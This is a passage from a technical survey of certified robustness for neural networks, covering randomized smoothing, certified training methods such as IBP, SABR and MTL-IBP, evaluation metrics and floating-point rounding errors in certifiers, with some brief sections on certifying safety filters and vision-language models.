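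To see both effects in one dimension, suppose the base network returns class A between −1 and 1 and class B elsewhere, and the input is 0.

| σ | Vote share of class A | Certified radius if pA were known exactly | Typical radius with 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 99.99% | 0.96 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 95.4% | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 1.0 | 68.3% | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 | 49.5% | none | none |

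At σ = 0.1, the certified radius is only 0.32 even when all 10,000 votes agree. Raising σ to 1.5 puts more than half of the noisy copies outside the interval, so class A loses the vote.

*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found the same rise and fall in trained networks, whose average certified radius peaked at a σ between 0.5 and 1.0. For a class region of limited size, the largest achievable radius also shrinks as the number of coordinates d grows, because the length of the noise grows as about σ√d and more of the noisy copies fall outside the region.

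### Letting the noise vary between inputs

The best σ differs from image to image, but choosing it separately for each input without restriction can make the certificate false, because a perturbation can then change σ as well as the votes. In the previous section's one-dimensional example, the base network returned class 2 between −0.613 and 0.613 and class 1 everywhere else. With σ = 10, the input 5 gets class 1 and a certified radius of about 17. But if the method chooses σ = 0.25 at the input 0, which is only 5 away, class 2 wins there with 99% of the vote. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) gives a similar counterexample to a method that searches for the best σ at each input.

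Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the noise level σ may vary between inputs as long as it is constant within the certified region. If every input within distance R_σ of x gets the same σ as x, the variable-noise classifier is identical within that distance to an ordinary smoothed classifier with that fixed σ. If the ordinary classifier has certified radius R_c at x, the prediction cannot change within the smaller of R_σ and R_c. Some earlier methods kept σ constant by storing a region around each previous input, so their results depended on the order of the inputs.

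Dual smoothing has two stages:

1. A small network, the variance estimator, picks σ from a short list such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The method smooths this network too, with its own fixed noise, and certifies that the choice of σ is constant within R_σ.
2. The method smooths the classifier with the chosen σ and certifies its prediction within R_c.

Each stage may use half of the permitted failure probability. If the estimator's choice is stable within 1.28 and the classifier's prediction within 0.64, the final radius is 0.64.

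To train the estimator, Sun and colleagues computed a rough radius for each training image at every σ on the list, using only 100 copies. The training target weights each σ in proportion to the exponential of its radius, so a wrong choice is penalized more when it loses more radius. The best σ gets a weight of 0.71 if the three radii are 0, 1.6 and 0, but only 0.36 if they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet when a diffusion model removes noise before classification. Multiscale smoothing, an earlier method, tries several noise levels and keeps the largest one that certifies the input.

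| Method | σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise, existing models | 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed noise, existing models | 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Dual, existing classifier | 0.5 or 1.0 | 67.8% | 54.6% | 40.4% | 28.0% | 15.6% |
| Multiscale, fine-tuned | 0.5 or 1.0 | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 0.5 or 1.0 | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

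Dual smoothing beats multiscale smoothing at the middle radii on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but a well-chosen fixed σ does better than either at most radii. On ImageNet, fixed noise of 0.5 has higher certified accuracy than dual smoothing at every radius up to 1.5, even without fine-tuning, and fixed noise of 1.0 does at 2.0. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, the fine-tuned dual method certified 45.3% of images, compared with 57.0% for fixed noise of 0.25. But at some large radii, it beat every fixed σ tested. At 2.0, for example, it certified 6.7% of images, compared with 4.9% for fixed noise of 1.0, although the fixed-noise classifier had no fine-tuning. The method is therefore most useful to someone who wants a single system for both small and large radii. It took 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 copies, about 60% longer than ordinary smoothing.

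### The cost of sampling

Certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 noisy copies took about 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card. *RRISE* calculates that certifying all 50,000 validation images at that rate would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

The simplest way to save time is to use fewer copies and accept smaller radii. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, derived an approximation for the share of the ideal average radius that n copies achieve:

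1 − 1.64 z/√n

For a failure probability of 0.001, z is about 3.29. The formula then gives 46% for 100 copies, 83% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000, assuming that nearly all inputs have a vote share above 0.7. Using fewer copies doesn't weaken the guarantee for each input, because the smaller sample only makes the radius more conservative.

Three methods from 2026 save much more time, but all of them weaken the guarantee:

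| Method | Runs of a network per input | Weakened guarantee | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace bridge | one, plus its derivatives | no proven bound on the smoothed classifier's votes | from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 |
| Learned surrogate | 1 instead of 10,000 | holds on average over inputs, with up to 25% failures in the main results | pays for its training after 50,000 to 100,000 inputs |
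| Proxy certificate | 51 instead of 2,000 | holds on average over inputs, with up to 5% false approvals | 39 times fewer runs |

Lin and colleagues run the network once and approximate most of it by a linear function near the input, so the class scores under noise approximately follow a Gaussian distribution. The **Laplace bridge** converts this into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities. The method then draws 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution instead of running the network on noisy images. On a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, this reduced the time per image from 691 to 1.4 seconds.

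Lin and colleagues call the result a formal guarantee, but these radii should not count as certified, because the confidence bound covers only the sampling from the Dirichlet distribution and not the error of the approximation. Their results suggest that this error can be very large. With σ = 0.5, a radius of 1.0 requires a vote share of 97.7%. For a CIFAR-10 network not trained on noise, ordinary smoothing certified 0% of images at that radius, while the Laplace bridge certified 75.2%. Ordinary smoothing measures the votes directly, so the 75.2% cannot describe the smoothed classifier. It cannot describe the unsmoothed network either, because attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks usually succeed at much smaller distances.

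*RRISE* trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote shares from the clean image. It then uses separate calibration images to find an offset which, subtracted from the predicted share of the top class, gives a lower bound on pA for most inputs. If the surrogate predicts 0.95 and the offset is 0.05, the bound is 0.90, which gives a radius of 0.32 at σ = 0.25.

On four image datasets, the share of images that the surrogate correctly labelled and certified at any positive radius was within 0.84 percentage points of the share from sampling 10,000 noisy copies of each image. But the main experiments allowed both methods a failure probability of 25%, far above the usual 0.1%. The surrogate's failure probability is also an average over inputs, so its bound could fail much more often on some kinds of image.

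The certified ball also applies only to the smoothed classifier, but the deployed system returns the surrogate's prediction. The surrogate is an ordinary network, so a small perturbation might change its prediction. The calibration doesn't rule this out, because it holds only for inputs from the same distribution as the calibration images, and an attacker's inputs come from a different one.

**Proxy certificates.** *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* replaces most of the certification with a quick test, which approves a prediction if the network's score for it on one noisy copy of the input exceeds a threshold. The method calibrates the threshold on 200 to 500 unlabelled images. It guarantees that, for at most 5% of inputs on average, the test approves a prediction that a perturbation has changed. Unlike the surrogate's guarantee, this one covers perturbed inputs, as long as the original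 images come from the same distribution as the calibration images.

To allow for perturbations of size r, the calibration has to meet a stricter limit than 5% on clean images:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ)

With σ = 0.5, the limit is 2.7% at r = 0.14, 0.4% at r = 0.5 and 0.08% at r = 0.75. A calibration set of 500 images cannot establish a rate below 1 in 501, or about 0.2%, so this version of the method cannot certify anything at r = 0.75, though a version that uses more sampling during calibration can.

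On ImageNet, 56.1% of predictions passed the proxy at a radius of 0.14, compared with 70.1% for sampling. At 0.5, 29.0% passed, compared with 54.7%. The proxy uses 51 runs, 50 to determine the label by majority vote and one to test it. Running the full certificate whenever a prediction failed the proxy raised the total share approved at 0.14 to 72.4%, but this took 829 runs on average, and the guarantee still held only on average over inputs.

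### Why average certified radius is a poor metric

Many papers compare smoothed classifiers by their average certified radius over a test set, counting mislabelled inputs as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) showed that very easy inputs dominate this average, because the radius rises steeply as pA approaches 1. Raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to the radius, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.49 adds nothing.

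As a result, a useless classifier can have a high average certified radius. For example, on a test set with two equally common classes and noise level σ = 1, a classifier that always predicts the same class has pA = 1 on half of the inputs and is wrong on the rest. Another classifier is right on every input with pA = 0.9.

| Noisy copies | Average radius, constant answer | Average radius, pA = 0.9 on every input |
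|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice as the number of copies grows, and beyond 200 copies the constant classifier always ranks higher. Its average has no upper limit, while the other classifier's cannot exceed 1.28.

Sun and colleagues also found that the metric had influenced research. They identified ten papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024 that changed the base network or its training and claimed the best results. Seven of these relied on average radius without improving certified accuracy at every radius. On CIFAR-10, the training methods with the highest average radii did worse on hard images than plain training on noisy images. To test the metric, the researchers discarded hard images during training and concentrated on easy ones, which produced the highest average radius yet on CIFAR-10.

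A larger radius on an easy image is an improvement, but the average radius doesn't show what happens to the other images. Sun and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of pA over the test set instead. A reader who also knows σ and the number of copies can use that distribution to estimate certified accuracy at any radius.

### The dimension limit for ℓ∞

An ℓ2 certificate gives weak ℓ∞ guarantees for large images, because converting the radius to ℓ∞ requires dividing it by √d, where d is the input dimension. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that a broad class of noise distributions cannot avoid this loss.

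Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- The noise in each coordinate is independent and has the same continuous, symmetric distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
- The top class has a vote share pA of at least one half.
- The certificate uses only pA and the runner-up's share pB, and has to hold for every base network with those shares.

The largest ℓp radius that such a certificate can give is then at most

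σ / (2√2 · d^(1/2 − 1/p)) × (1/√(1 − pA) + 1/√pB)

For ℓ2, the exponent of d is zero, so the limit doesn't depend on the number of coordinates. For any p above 2, the limit shrinks as d grows. For ℓ∞, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, the same rate as for a converted Gaussian certificate.

The proof uses a base network whose output depends only on the sum of the input's coordinates. Independent noise partly cancels in this sum, so the sum's standard deviation is only σ√d. An attacker who moves every coordinate by ε in the same direction shifts the sum by dε, so an ε of a few times σ/√d is enough to change the prediction to the runner-up class.

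With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the ℓ∞ limit is 16/255 for CIFAR-10 images and 2.3/255 for ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels. Gaussian noise certifies radii of 5.3/255 and 0.8/255 respectively. Some other distributions certify far smaller radii. For example, with uniform noise between −b and b in each coordinate, the ℓ∞ radius is below 2b/d regardless of the vote shares.

Raising σ in proportion to √d would cancel the effect, but because pixel values only run from 0 to 1, that much noise would hide the image. Higher-resolution images can tolerate somewhat more noise because neighbouring pixels carry similar information.

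Smoothed classifiers may still be robust in ℓ∞, because the theorem shows only that the vote shares are not enough to prove it. A certificate that uses more information could give larger radii. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), a survey, gives the example of double sampling, which also measures the votes under a second noise distribution.

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024), which is unrelated to the two-stage method above, describes a dimension-dependent limit on the certified radius for ℓ2 as well. In dimension d, the limit is 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains a share pA of the noise. For Gaussian noise in many dimensions, the ball's radius is about σ√d, so the factors of √d cancel and the limit is about 5σ. The certified ℓ2 radius therefore shrinks with dimension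 only if the noise per coordinate has to shrink too.

### Rotations and translations

DeformRS, a smoothing method from 2021, adds noise to the parameters of a deformation instead of to pixels. To certify rotations, it rotates the image by random angles and takes a majority vote over the predictions. The Gaussian theorem then applies to the angle, so noise with a standard deviation of 10° and pA = 0.9 give a certified radius of 12.8°. For translations, the noise is a random horizontal and vertical shift, and the radius is a distance in pixels.

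The dimension limit is not a problem with only one or two parameters. The certificate also covers images far outside any useful ℓ2 ball, since rotating a photograph by 10° can change most of its pixels. But it doesn't cover an attacker who also changes individual pixels. Digital rotation interpolates between pixels and cuts off corners, so rotating an image twice gives slightly different pixels from rotating it once by the total angle. A certificate for an image that an attacker has already rotated has to allow for this difference.

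### Inputs that mix text and images

An attacker may be able to change two kinds of input at once, such as an image and its caption. Separate certificates for the two cannot simply be combined, because each assumes the other input stays fixed. Suppose a class has 90% of the vote, and permitted changes to the image could remove up to 35 percentage points, as could permitted changes to the caption. Changing only one leaves the class with a majority, but changing both might not.

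*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* adds Gaussian noise to the image and replaces random tokens (words or parts of words) in the text. It then finds the worst case for image and text changes together by solving an equation with one unknown. The resulting certificate covers up to d changed tokens combined with an ℓ2 image change of up to r.

The main test used LLaVA-Guard, a model that labels combinations of text and images as safe or unsafe. In the test examples, the text and the image were each safe alone but unsafe together. The average certified image radius was 3.99 when only the image could change, and 3.76 when an attacker could also add one token to the end of the text. When the attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the text, the average number of changed tokens certified was only 0.33, partly because one or two words often determine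 whether a prompt is unsafe.

These image radii are large because the filter labels an input unsafe if more than 0.0046% of noisy copies look unsafe, instead of requiring a majority. With that threshold and σ = 1, an input that looks unsafe in half of the copies has an ℓ2 radius of 3.91, whereas under a majority vote its radius would be zero. Near the edge of the certified region, only about one copy in 22,000 may look unsafe, so a filter that draws 10,000 copies could easily miss the unsafe input. Such a low threshold could also cause many false alarms on safe inputs. Certifying one example for several text budgets took about 500 seconds on an H100, a data-centre processor.

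### Vision-language models

A vision-language model answers a text prompt about an image, and its answers can vary in wording without changing in meaning. Seferis and colleagues therefore certify the type of answer. They add noise to the image, leave the prompt unchanged, and use a second language model to judge whether each answer is harmful. If most answers are harmless, the certificate guarantees that most will still be harmless after any image change within the ℓ2 radius. It doesn't guarantee that every answer will be harmless, and it doesn't cover changes to the prompt. The same approach works for a robot that chooses from a fixed list of actions.

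The judge can make mistakes. If it errs at the same rate e for both types of answer, and q is the lower bound on the share it calls harmless, then a lower bound on the true share is

(q − e)/(1 − 2e)

When q is above one half and e is below one half, this is never less than q, so q is safe to use even if e is unknown. But real judges may make one kind of mistake more often than the other. If 60% of answers are harmless and the judge passes all of them plus a quarter of the harmful ones, it will label 70% harmless, and the certified radius may be too large.

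Seferis and colleagues tested LLaVA 1.6, an open model, on harmful requests from earlier research in which altered images had made models comply. With σ = 0.5, the average radius was similar to that of image classifiers. The method could not certify every prompt, because the model gave mostly harmful answers to some of them under noise. Using 100 noisy copies of each image instead of 10,000 halved the average radius and lowered certified accuracy by about 15%. On four data-centre processors, 100 copies took only 2.8 seconds, compared with about 1.6 seconds for a single answer, because the model can process many images in parallel.

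## Training a network so that its radii can be certified

Ordinary training usually produces networks with certified radii close to zero. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small MNIST networks to an average accuracy of 99.5% and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 100 test images for each. On average, it proved robustness for 82% of the images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.006, but for only 22% at 0.008. A radius of 0.008 lets each pixel change by at most about 2 levels out of 255, while researchers who train networks for certification usually aim for a radius of 0.1 or 0.3 on MNIST.

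The small radii have two causes. Ordinary training rewards correct answers only on the training images, so the decision boundary can pass very close to them. It also doesn't keep the verifier's bounds tight, so the verifier can prove only part of the true radius. Adversarial training addresses the first problem, and certified training addresses both.

### Adversarial training

Both approaches start from the same objective:

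minimise over the weights: the average over training images of max { L(x + δ, y) : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε }

L is the cross-entropy loss, which decreases as the score of the correct class y increases relative to the other scores. Finding the inner maximum exactly is as hard as exact verification, so every practical method approximates it.

Adversarial training approximates it with an attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD):

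1. Start from a random point in the ball around the training image.
2. Take several small steps that increase the loss, returning to the ball whenever a step leaves it.
3. Update the network's weights to reduce the loss at the final point.

The loss at any single point is at most the maximum, so this procedure minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) applied PGD training to a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255. The network labelled 88.7% of unmodified images correctly, compared with 91.3% after ordinary training, and had 72.4% accuracy under attack. But a complete verifier, given 1,000 seconds per image, could not certify any of the first ten test images. Ten images alone would be weak evidence, but the result was the same in all ten combinations of dataset, radius and adversarial training method tested.

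A small change to the two-neuron network shows how a network can be robust without being easy to certify. Compare its margin with that of a simpler network:

g(x) = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

k(x) = 1 − 2 ReLU(x₁)

Within an ℓ∞ distance ε of the origin, the smallest margin of each network is 1 − 2ε, so adversarial training at the origin does not favour either one. Interval bounds, however, give a lower bound of 1 − 4ε for g and the exact minimum, 1 − 2ε, for k.

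### Certified training with intervals

Certified training replaces the inner maximum with an upper bound. For each wrong class k, a bound propagation method computes a lower bound mₖ on the correct class's lead over k throughout the ball. The training loss is then

log(1 + Σₖ exp(−mₖ))

The loss computed from the bounds is never smaller than the worst-case loss. Gradient descent can reduce it by making the network more robust or by making the bounds tighter.

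With interval bounds, the method is called interval training or IBP. The table shows the losses for g at the origin with ε = 0.3:

| Training | Margin used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.31 |
| Adversarial, if the attack finds the worst point | 0.4 | 0.51 |
| Interval | −0.2 | 0.80 |

Replacing g with k would lower the interval loss to 0.51. But k ignores x₂, which would reduce accuracy if x₂ carried useful information. Real networks trained with intervals also lose accuracy. Mao and colleagues' interval-trained network had a certified accuracy of 56.0% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but it labelled only 67.5% of unmodified images correctly.

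Interval training takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training, while adversarial training with ten attack steps takes about eleven times as much.

### Increasing the radius gradually

In an untrained network, the intervals can widen rapidly from layer to layer, so starting at the full radius would make training unstable. Training therefore begins at ε = 0 and increases it slowly. For a target of 8/255, Mao and colleagues increased ε over 120 of 240 passes through the data. In a common schedule, ε grows exponentially for the first quarter of the increase and linearly after that.

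Early interval training needed hundreds of passes over the training data to raise the perturbation radius gradually to its target. Researchers shortened this schedule by choosing initial weights that stop the intervals from exploding and by normalising the inputs to each ReLU. In *Adaptive Certified Training*, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023) found that removing the schedule reduced both accuracy and robustness for every method they tested.

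Early schedules also moved gradually from the ordinary loss to the interval loss. Later researchers dropped this transition as unnecessary, but *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* found that it was important for the best results.

### Why loose bounds can train better networks

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, notes that training with the loosest relaxations has produced the best networks, though one would expect a tighter upper bound to make a better training loss. CROWN-IBP, for example, uses intervals for the hidden layers and tighter linear bounds for the output. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, Mao and colleagues certified 32.6% of images after training with CROWN-IBP and 35.3% after training with plain intervals.

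The pattern has exceptions. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP reached 57.1%, slightly better than the 56.0% reached with intervals. More tuning later raised CROWN-IBP's result to 60.9%.

One explanation is that tighter bounds make the loss harder to minimise. Mao and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that such losses are less smooth, can jump, and react more strongly to small changes in the weights. A jump can arise in CROWN because its rule allows the lower line of a ReLU to have a slope of only 0 or 1. In the earlier example with margin 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the second neuron is exactly where the slope switches. At ε = 0.3, an arbitrarily small change to that neuron's bias can therefore move the bound on the margin from 0.4 to 0.1, while the interval bound stays at 0.4.

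Another explanation is that interval training changes the network until the intervals fit it. Researchers measure this fit by propagation tightness, the width of the best possible output interval divided by the width that interval propagation gives. For a purely linear network, one can calculate tightness by comparing the product of the weight matrices with the product of their absolute values. In the earlier example of adding x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, the tightness is 0.5 because interval propagation gives twice the true width.

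*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) summarises earlier findings that interval bounds are looser in deeper and wider networks before training, but that interval training tightens them if the network is wide enough. The looseness of intervals on an ordinary network is therefore a poor predictor of their looseness after interval training. For Mao and colleagues' interval-trained network at 2/255, intervals alone certified 54.2% of images, and accuracy under attack was 56.1%, so tighter bounds could have added at most 1.9 percentage points.

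### Small boxes and mixed losses

Tight intervals require strong restrictions on the weights, and these restrictions reduce accuracy. Newer methods relax the restrictions by applying intervals to only part of the ball or by reducing the intervals' contribution to the loss.

SABR first runs an attack to find a point with a high loss. It then propagates intervals from a small box around that point, with radius λε, moving the box inward if needed to keep it within the ball. Suppose λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, and the attack on g finds (0.3, 0). The box is then centred at (0.27, 0) with radius 0.03, and its interval bound on the margin is 0.34. The true worst margin over the ball is 0.4, and intervals over the whole ball give a bound of −0.2.

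MTL-IBP instead computes both losses and mixes them:

(1 − α) × adversarial loss + α × interval loss

In the example, the mixed loss is 0.52 with α = 0.01 and 0.66 with α = 0.5.

Neither loss is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss proves nothing. This does not weaken the final certificates, because a sound verifier checks the network after training. But intervals are no longer good enough for that check, as Mao and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 show:

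| Training | Accuracy on unmodified images | Certified by intervals | Certified by a complete verifier | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 67.5% | 54.2% | 56.0% | 56.1% |
| SABR | 77.9% | 12.1% | 63.6% | 65.6% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 0.6% | 64.4% | 67.7% |

The complete verifier works well here because few neurons are unstable, between 1.5% and 3.4% in the MTL-IBP network. Even so, certifying that network's test images took about 75 hours.

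Larger radii need more of the interval loss. Mao and colleagues' best settings were λ = 0.1 and α = 0.01 for a radius of 2/255, but λ = 0.7 and α = 0.5 for 8/255. As α falls, accuracy on unmodified images rises steadily, while certified accuracy rises at first and then drops sharply.

### A separate radius for each image

Networks trained by different methods tend to fail certification on the same images. Mao and colleagues compared six certified training methods on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, and 5,206 of the 10,000 test images could not be certified with any of them. If the failures were independent, the expected number would be 766. Some images therefore seem intrinsically hard to certify, and using the same ε for every image may lower accuracy in pursuit of a radius that many images cannot reach.

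Nurlanov and colleagues use a separate radius for each training image. Their method searches for the ε, up to a fixed maximum, at which the interval bound on the margin reaches zero, then computes the interval loss at that radius. For g at the origin, the bound is 1 − 4ε, so the method would train at ε = 0.25. Lowering the loss there raises the bound above zero and so increases the certified radius. If the network mislabels an image, the radius is zero and training on that image is ordinary training. The search usually needs only two to four iterations.

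On CIFAR-10, at 75% accuracy on unmodified images, the average certified radius was 18% of the maximum, compared with 9% for interval training. The comparison with SABR is less convincing because Nurlanov and colleagues certified all networks with intervals alone, and intervals miss most of what a complete verifier can prove about networks trained with SABR.

### Separating real gains from tuning

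Mao and colleagues implemented the main methods in one code library, with the same architecture and verifier, and tuned each one. They also corrected errors in how earlier code normalised the data inside the network. Almost every method did better than in its original paper, even though those papers reported the best of three runs.

The older methods often gained the most, so the newer ones lost part of their lead. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP's lead over interval training in certified accuracy fell from the published 10.4 percentage points to 8.4. At 8/255, it fell from 0.5 points to 0.1, although MTL-IBP was still 5.8 points more accurate on unmodified images.

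*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* tuned the methods further, with 300 trials per method for each dataset and radius. At 8/255, interval training and MTL-IBP again had almost the same certified accuracy, and MTL-IBP's lead on unmodified images fell to 3.2 points. Mixing the losses therefore gives a large gain at 2/255, but at 8/255 it mainly improves accuracy on unmodified images.

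Most of these figures are probably too high, because researchers commonly choose the settings that do best on the test set. When the 2026 study chose settings on separate validation images, the results at 2/255 were consistently worse. Holding back a fifth of the training images for validation may explain part of the drop.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Two methods from 2026 try to recover some of the accuracy of adversarially trained networks through distillation, in which such a network serves as the teacher for the network that will be certified. One of them, De Palma's CC-DIST, trains the student to match the teacher's activations just before the last layer.

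Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, match the class probabilities instead. Their method, AD-CERT, replaces MTL-IBP's adversarial loss with a measure of how far the student's probabilities on an attacked image differ from the teacher's on the original. If the teacher assigns 0.8 to "cat" and 0.1 to "dog", the student's logit for "cat" should exceed its logit for "dog" by log 8, or about 2.1. This target is finite, whereas in ordinary adversarial training a larger gap always lowers the loss.

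The table gives results for CIFAR-10, with a separate network for each radius:

| Method | Unmodified images, trained for 2/255 | Certified at 2/255 | Unmodified images, trained for 8/255 | Certified at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| SABR, retuned in 2026 | 82.0% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 35.0% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned in 2026 | 79.9% | 64.5% | 54.2% | 35.3% |
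| CC-DIST | 81.6% | 64.6% | 55.1% | 35.5% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| SortNet | 67.7% | 56.9% | 54.8% | 40.4% |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of the ReLU networks, but its lead over CC-DIST is at most half a point. Melis and colleagues found a larger lead, 5.4 points at 2/255, when they ran both methods with the settings chosen for AD-CERT. CC-DIST scored nearly 5 points below its published result in that comparison. On Tiny ImageNet, tuning made more difference than distillation. At 1/255, AD-CERT certified 28.2% of images, while the retuned MTL-IBP certified 30.7%.

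SortNet, an older Lipschitz-bounded network based on ℓ∞ distances, has much higher certified accuracy at 8/255 than all the ReLU networks. Randomized smoothing may give the best results at 2/255. Mao and colleagues concluded that deterministic methods are better for ℓ∞, but the smoothing method in their comparison certified only 52.0%. Salman and colleagues reached 68.2% by converting an ℓ2 radius.

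Both Mao and colleagues and Melis and colleagues used only the standard training sets, so adding generated images might raise these figures. Le and Cao list a 2024 study by Altstidl and colleagues in which generated data improved certified accuracy by up to 3.95 points.

### The gap to empirical robustness

Melis and colleagues' teachers and students have the same architecture, so comparing them shows what certifiability costs on CIFAR-10:

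| Radius | Network | Accuracy on unmodified images | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | Student | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | Student | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

The student's certified accuracy is 7.3 points below the teacher's accuracy under attack at 2/255, and 6.2 points below it at 8/255. Less than one point of the gap at 8/255 comes from images that the verifier could not settle. The rest arises because the student is less accurate under attack than the teacher, which a better verifier could not change.

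The loss of accuracy on unmodified images is larger. The student trained for 8/255 mislabels 46% of them, compared with 9% for a network with ordinary training. The gap to the best empirical robustness is probably wider than it appears in the table, since larger networks trained on far more data have reached about 74% accuracy under attack.

### Variation between random seeds

Le and Cao trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their random seed, which determines a network's initial weights and the order of its training images. Ordinary accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points across the ten networks, while certified accuracy at a radius of 0.007 had a standard deviation of 28.9 points around a mean of 54.3%. For ten networks that detect frost in images of Mars, the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points.

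On MNIST, the networks that did well on the first 50 test images also did well on the other 50, with a correlation of at least 0.97. So the differences between these networks were not due to which images Le and Cao happened to test. On the Mars images, the correlation fell as low as 0.31.

Le and Cao compared these spreads with the largest improvements in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reported confidence intervals. The improvements ranged from 2 to 10 points, and Le and Cao concluded that such results are likely unconvincing.

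That conclusion goes too far, because their networks were trained in the ordinary way, while most of the 11 papers used training methods or architectures designed for certification. The choice of radius also exaggerates the spread between seeds. Most of the MNIST networks' certified radii were close to 0.007, so a new seed could move most of the images across the threshold by changing every radius by 15%. When Mao and colleagues repeated certified training on CIFAR-10 with three seeds, the standard deviations were between 0.1 and 0.7 points.

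Over three seeds at 8/255, Melis and colleagues measured an average certified accuracy of 35.8% for AD-CERT, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and 35.1% for MTL-IBP, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Three runs of each are too few to establish that AD-CERT is better. MTL-IBP's lead of 8.4 points over interval training at 2/255 is far larger than these standard deviations, but many recent improvements are not.

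## Checking that a certificate holds for the deployed model

Most proofs of robustness treat the network as a function on the real numbers, but a deployed network computes with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. Rounding can make a certificate false by causing the certifier to compute too large a radius, or by making the deployed network's output differ from the one in the proof. Mistakes in the proof or the code can also make a certificate false, and the errors they cause are often much larger.

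### Rounding in the certifier

At the origin, a linear classifier with score 1 − x₁ − x₂ has a robust ℓ2 radius of 1/√2, or about 0.7071. A computer that kept only three digits would round √2 to 1.41 and certify a radius of 1/1.41, or about 0.709. A perturbation of length 0.708 straight towards the boundary would change the label, even though it is within the certified radius.

Real computers keep about 7 digits in 32-bit arithmetic and 16 in 64-bit, so the gap is usually tiny. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, showed that an attacker can still find it. For a linear classifier, their attack takes a perturbation as long as the computed radius and points it straight at the boundary. It then tries thousands of neighbouring floating-point perturbations until one changes the label. The length of the perturbation is also subject to rounding, so they measured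 it in two ways:

| Classifier and certificate | Success, length in ordinary floating point | Success, length rounded up to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers, exact formula | about 50% | about 5% |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits, exact formula | up to 23.2% | up to 0.16% |
| Network with one hidden neuron, β-CROWN | 2.6% | not tested |
| Network with 100 hidden neurons, integer programming | 15.8% | not tested |
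| Randomized smoothing on MNIST | up to 21.1% | not tested |

The last column is stronger evidence because it counts only perturbations that are certainly within the radius. The figures for β-CROWN and integer programming come from an unusually hard test. The researchers first found an adversarial example, then used the verifier to try to prove robustness at exactly that distance. The rate of false proofs would probably be much lower than 15.8% at a radius chosen in advance.

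Subtracting a small constant from every radius does not solve the problem, because no fixed constant is safe for every model. Jin and colleagues built a linear classifier whose computed radius was wrong by about 1,000, though the relative error was tiny because the radius was above 10¹⁶.

Their solution is interval arithmetic, which stores a lower and an upper bound for every number and always rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up. In the three-digit example, √2 lies between 1.41 and 1.42, so the radius lies between 0.704 and 0.710, and the certifier returns the lower bound, 0.704. With this change, the attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded.

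### Rounding in the network

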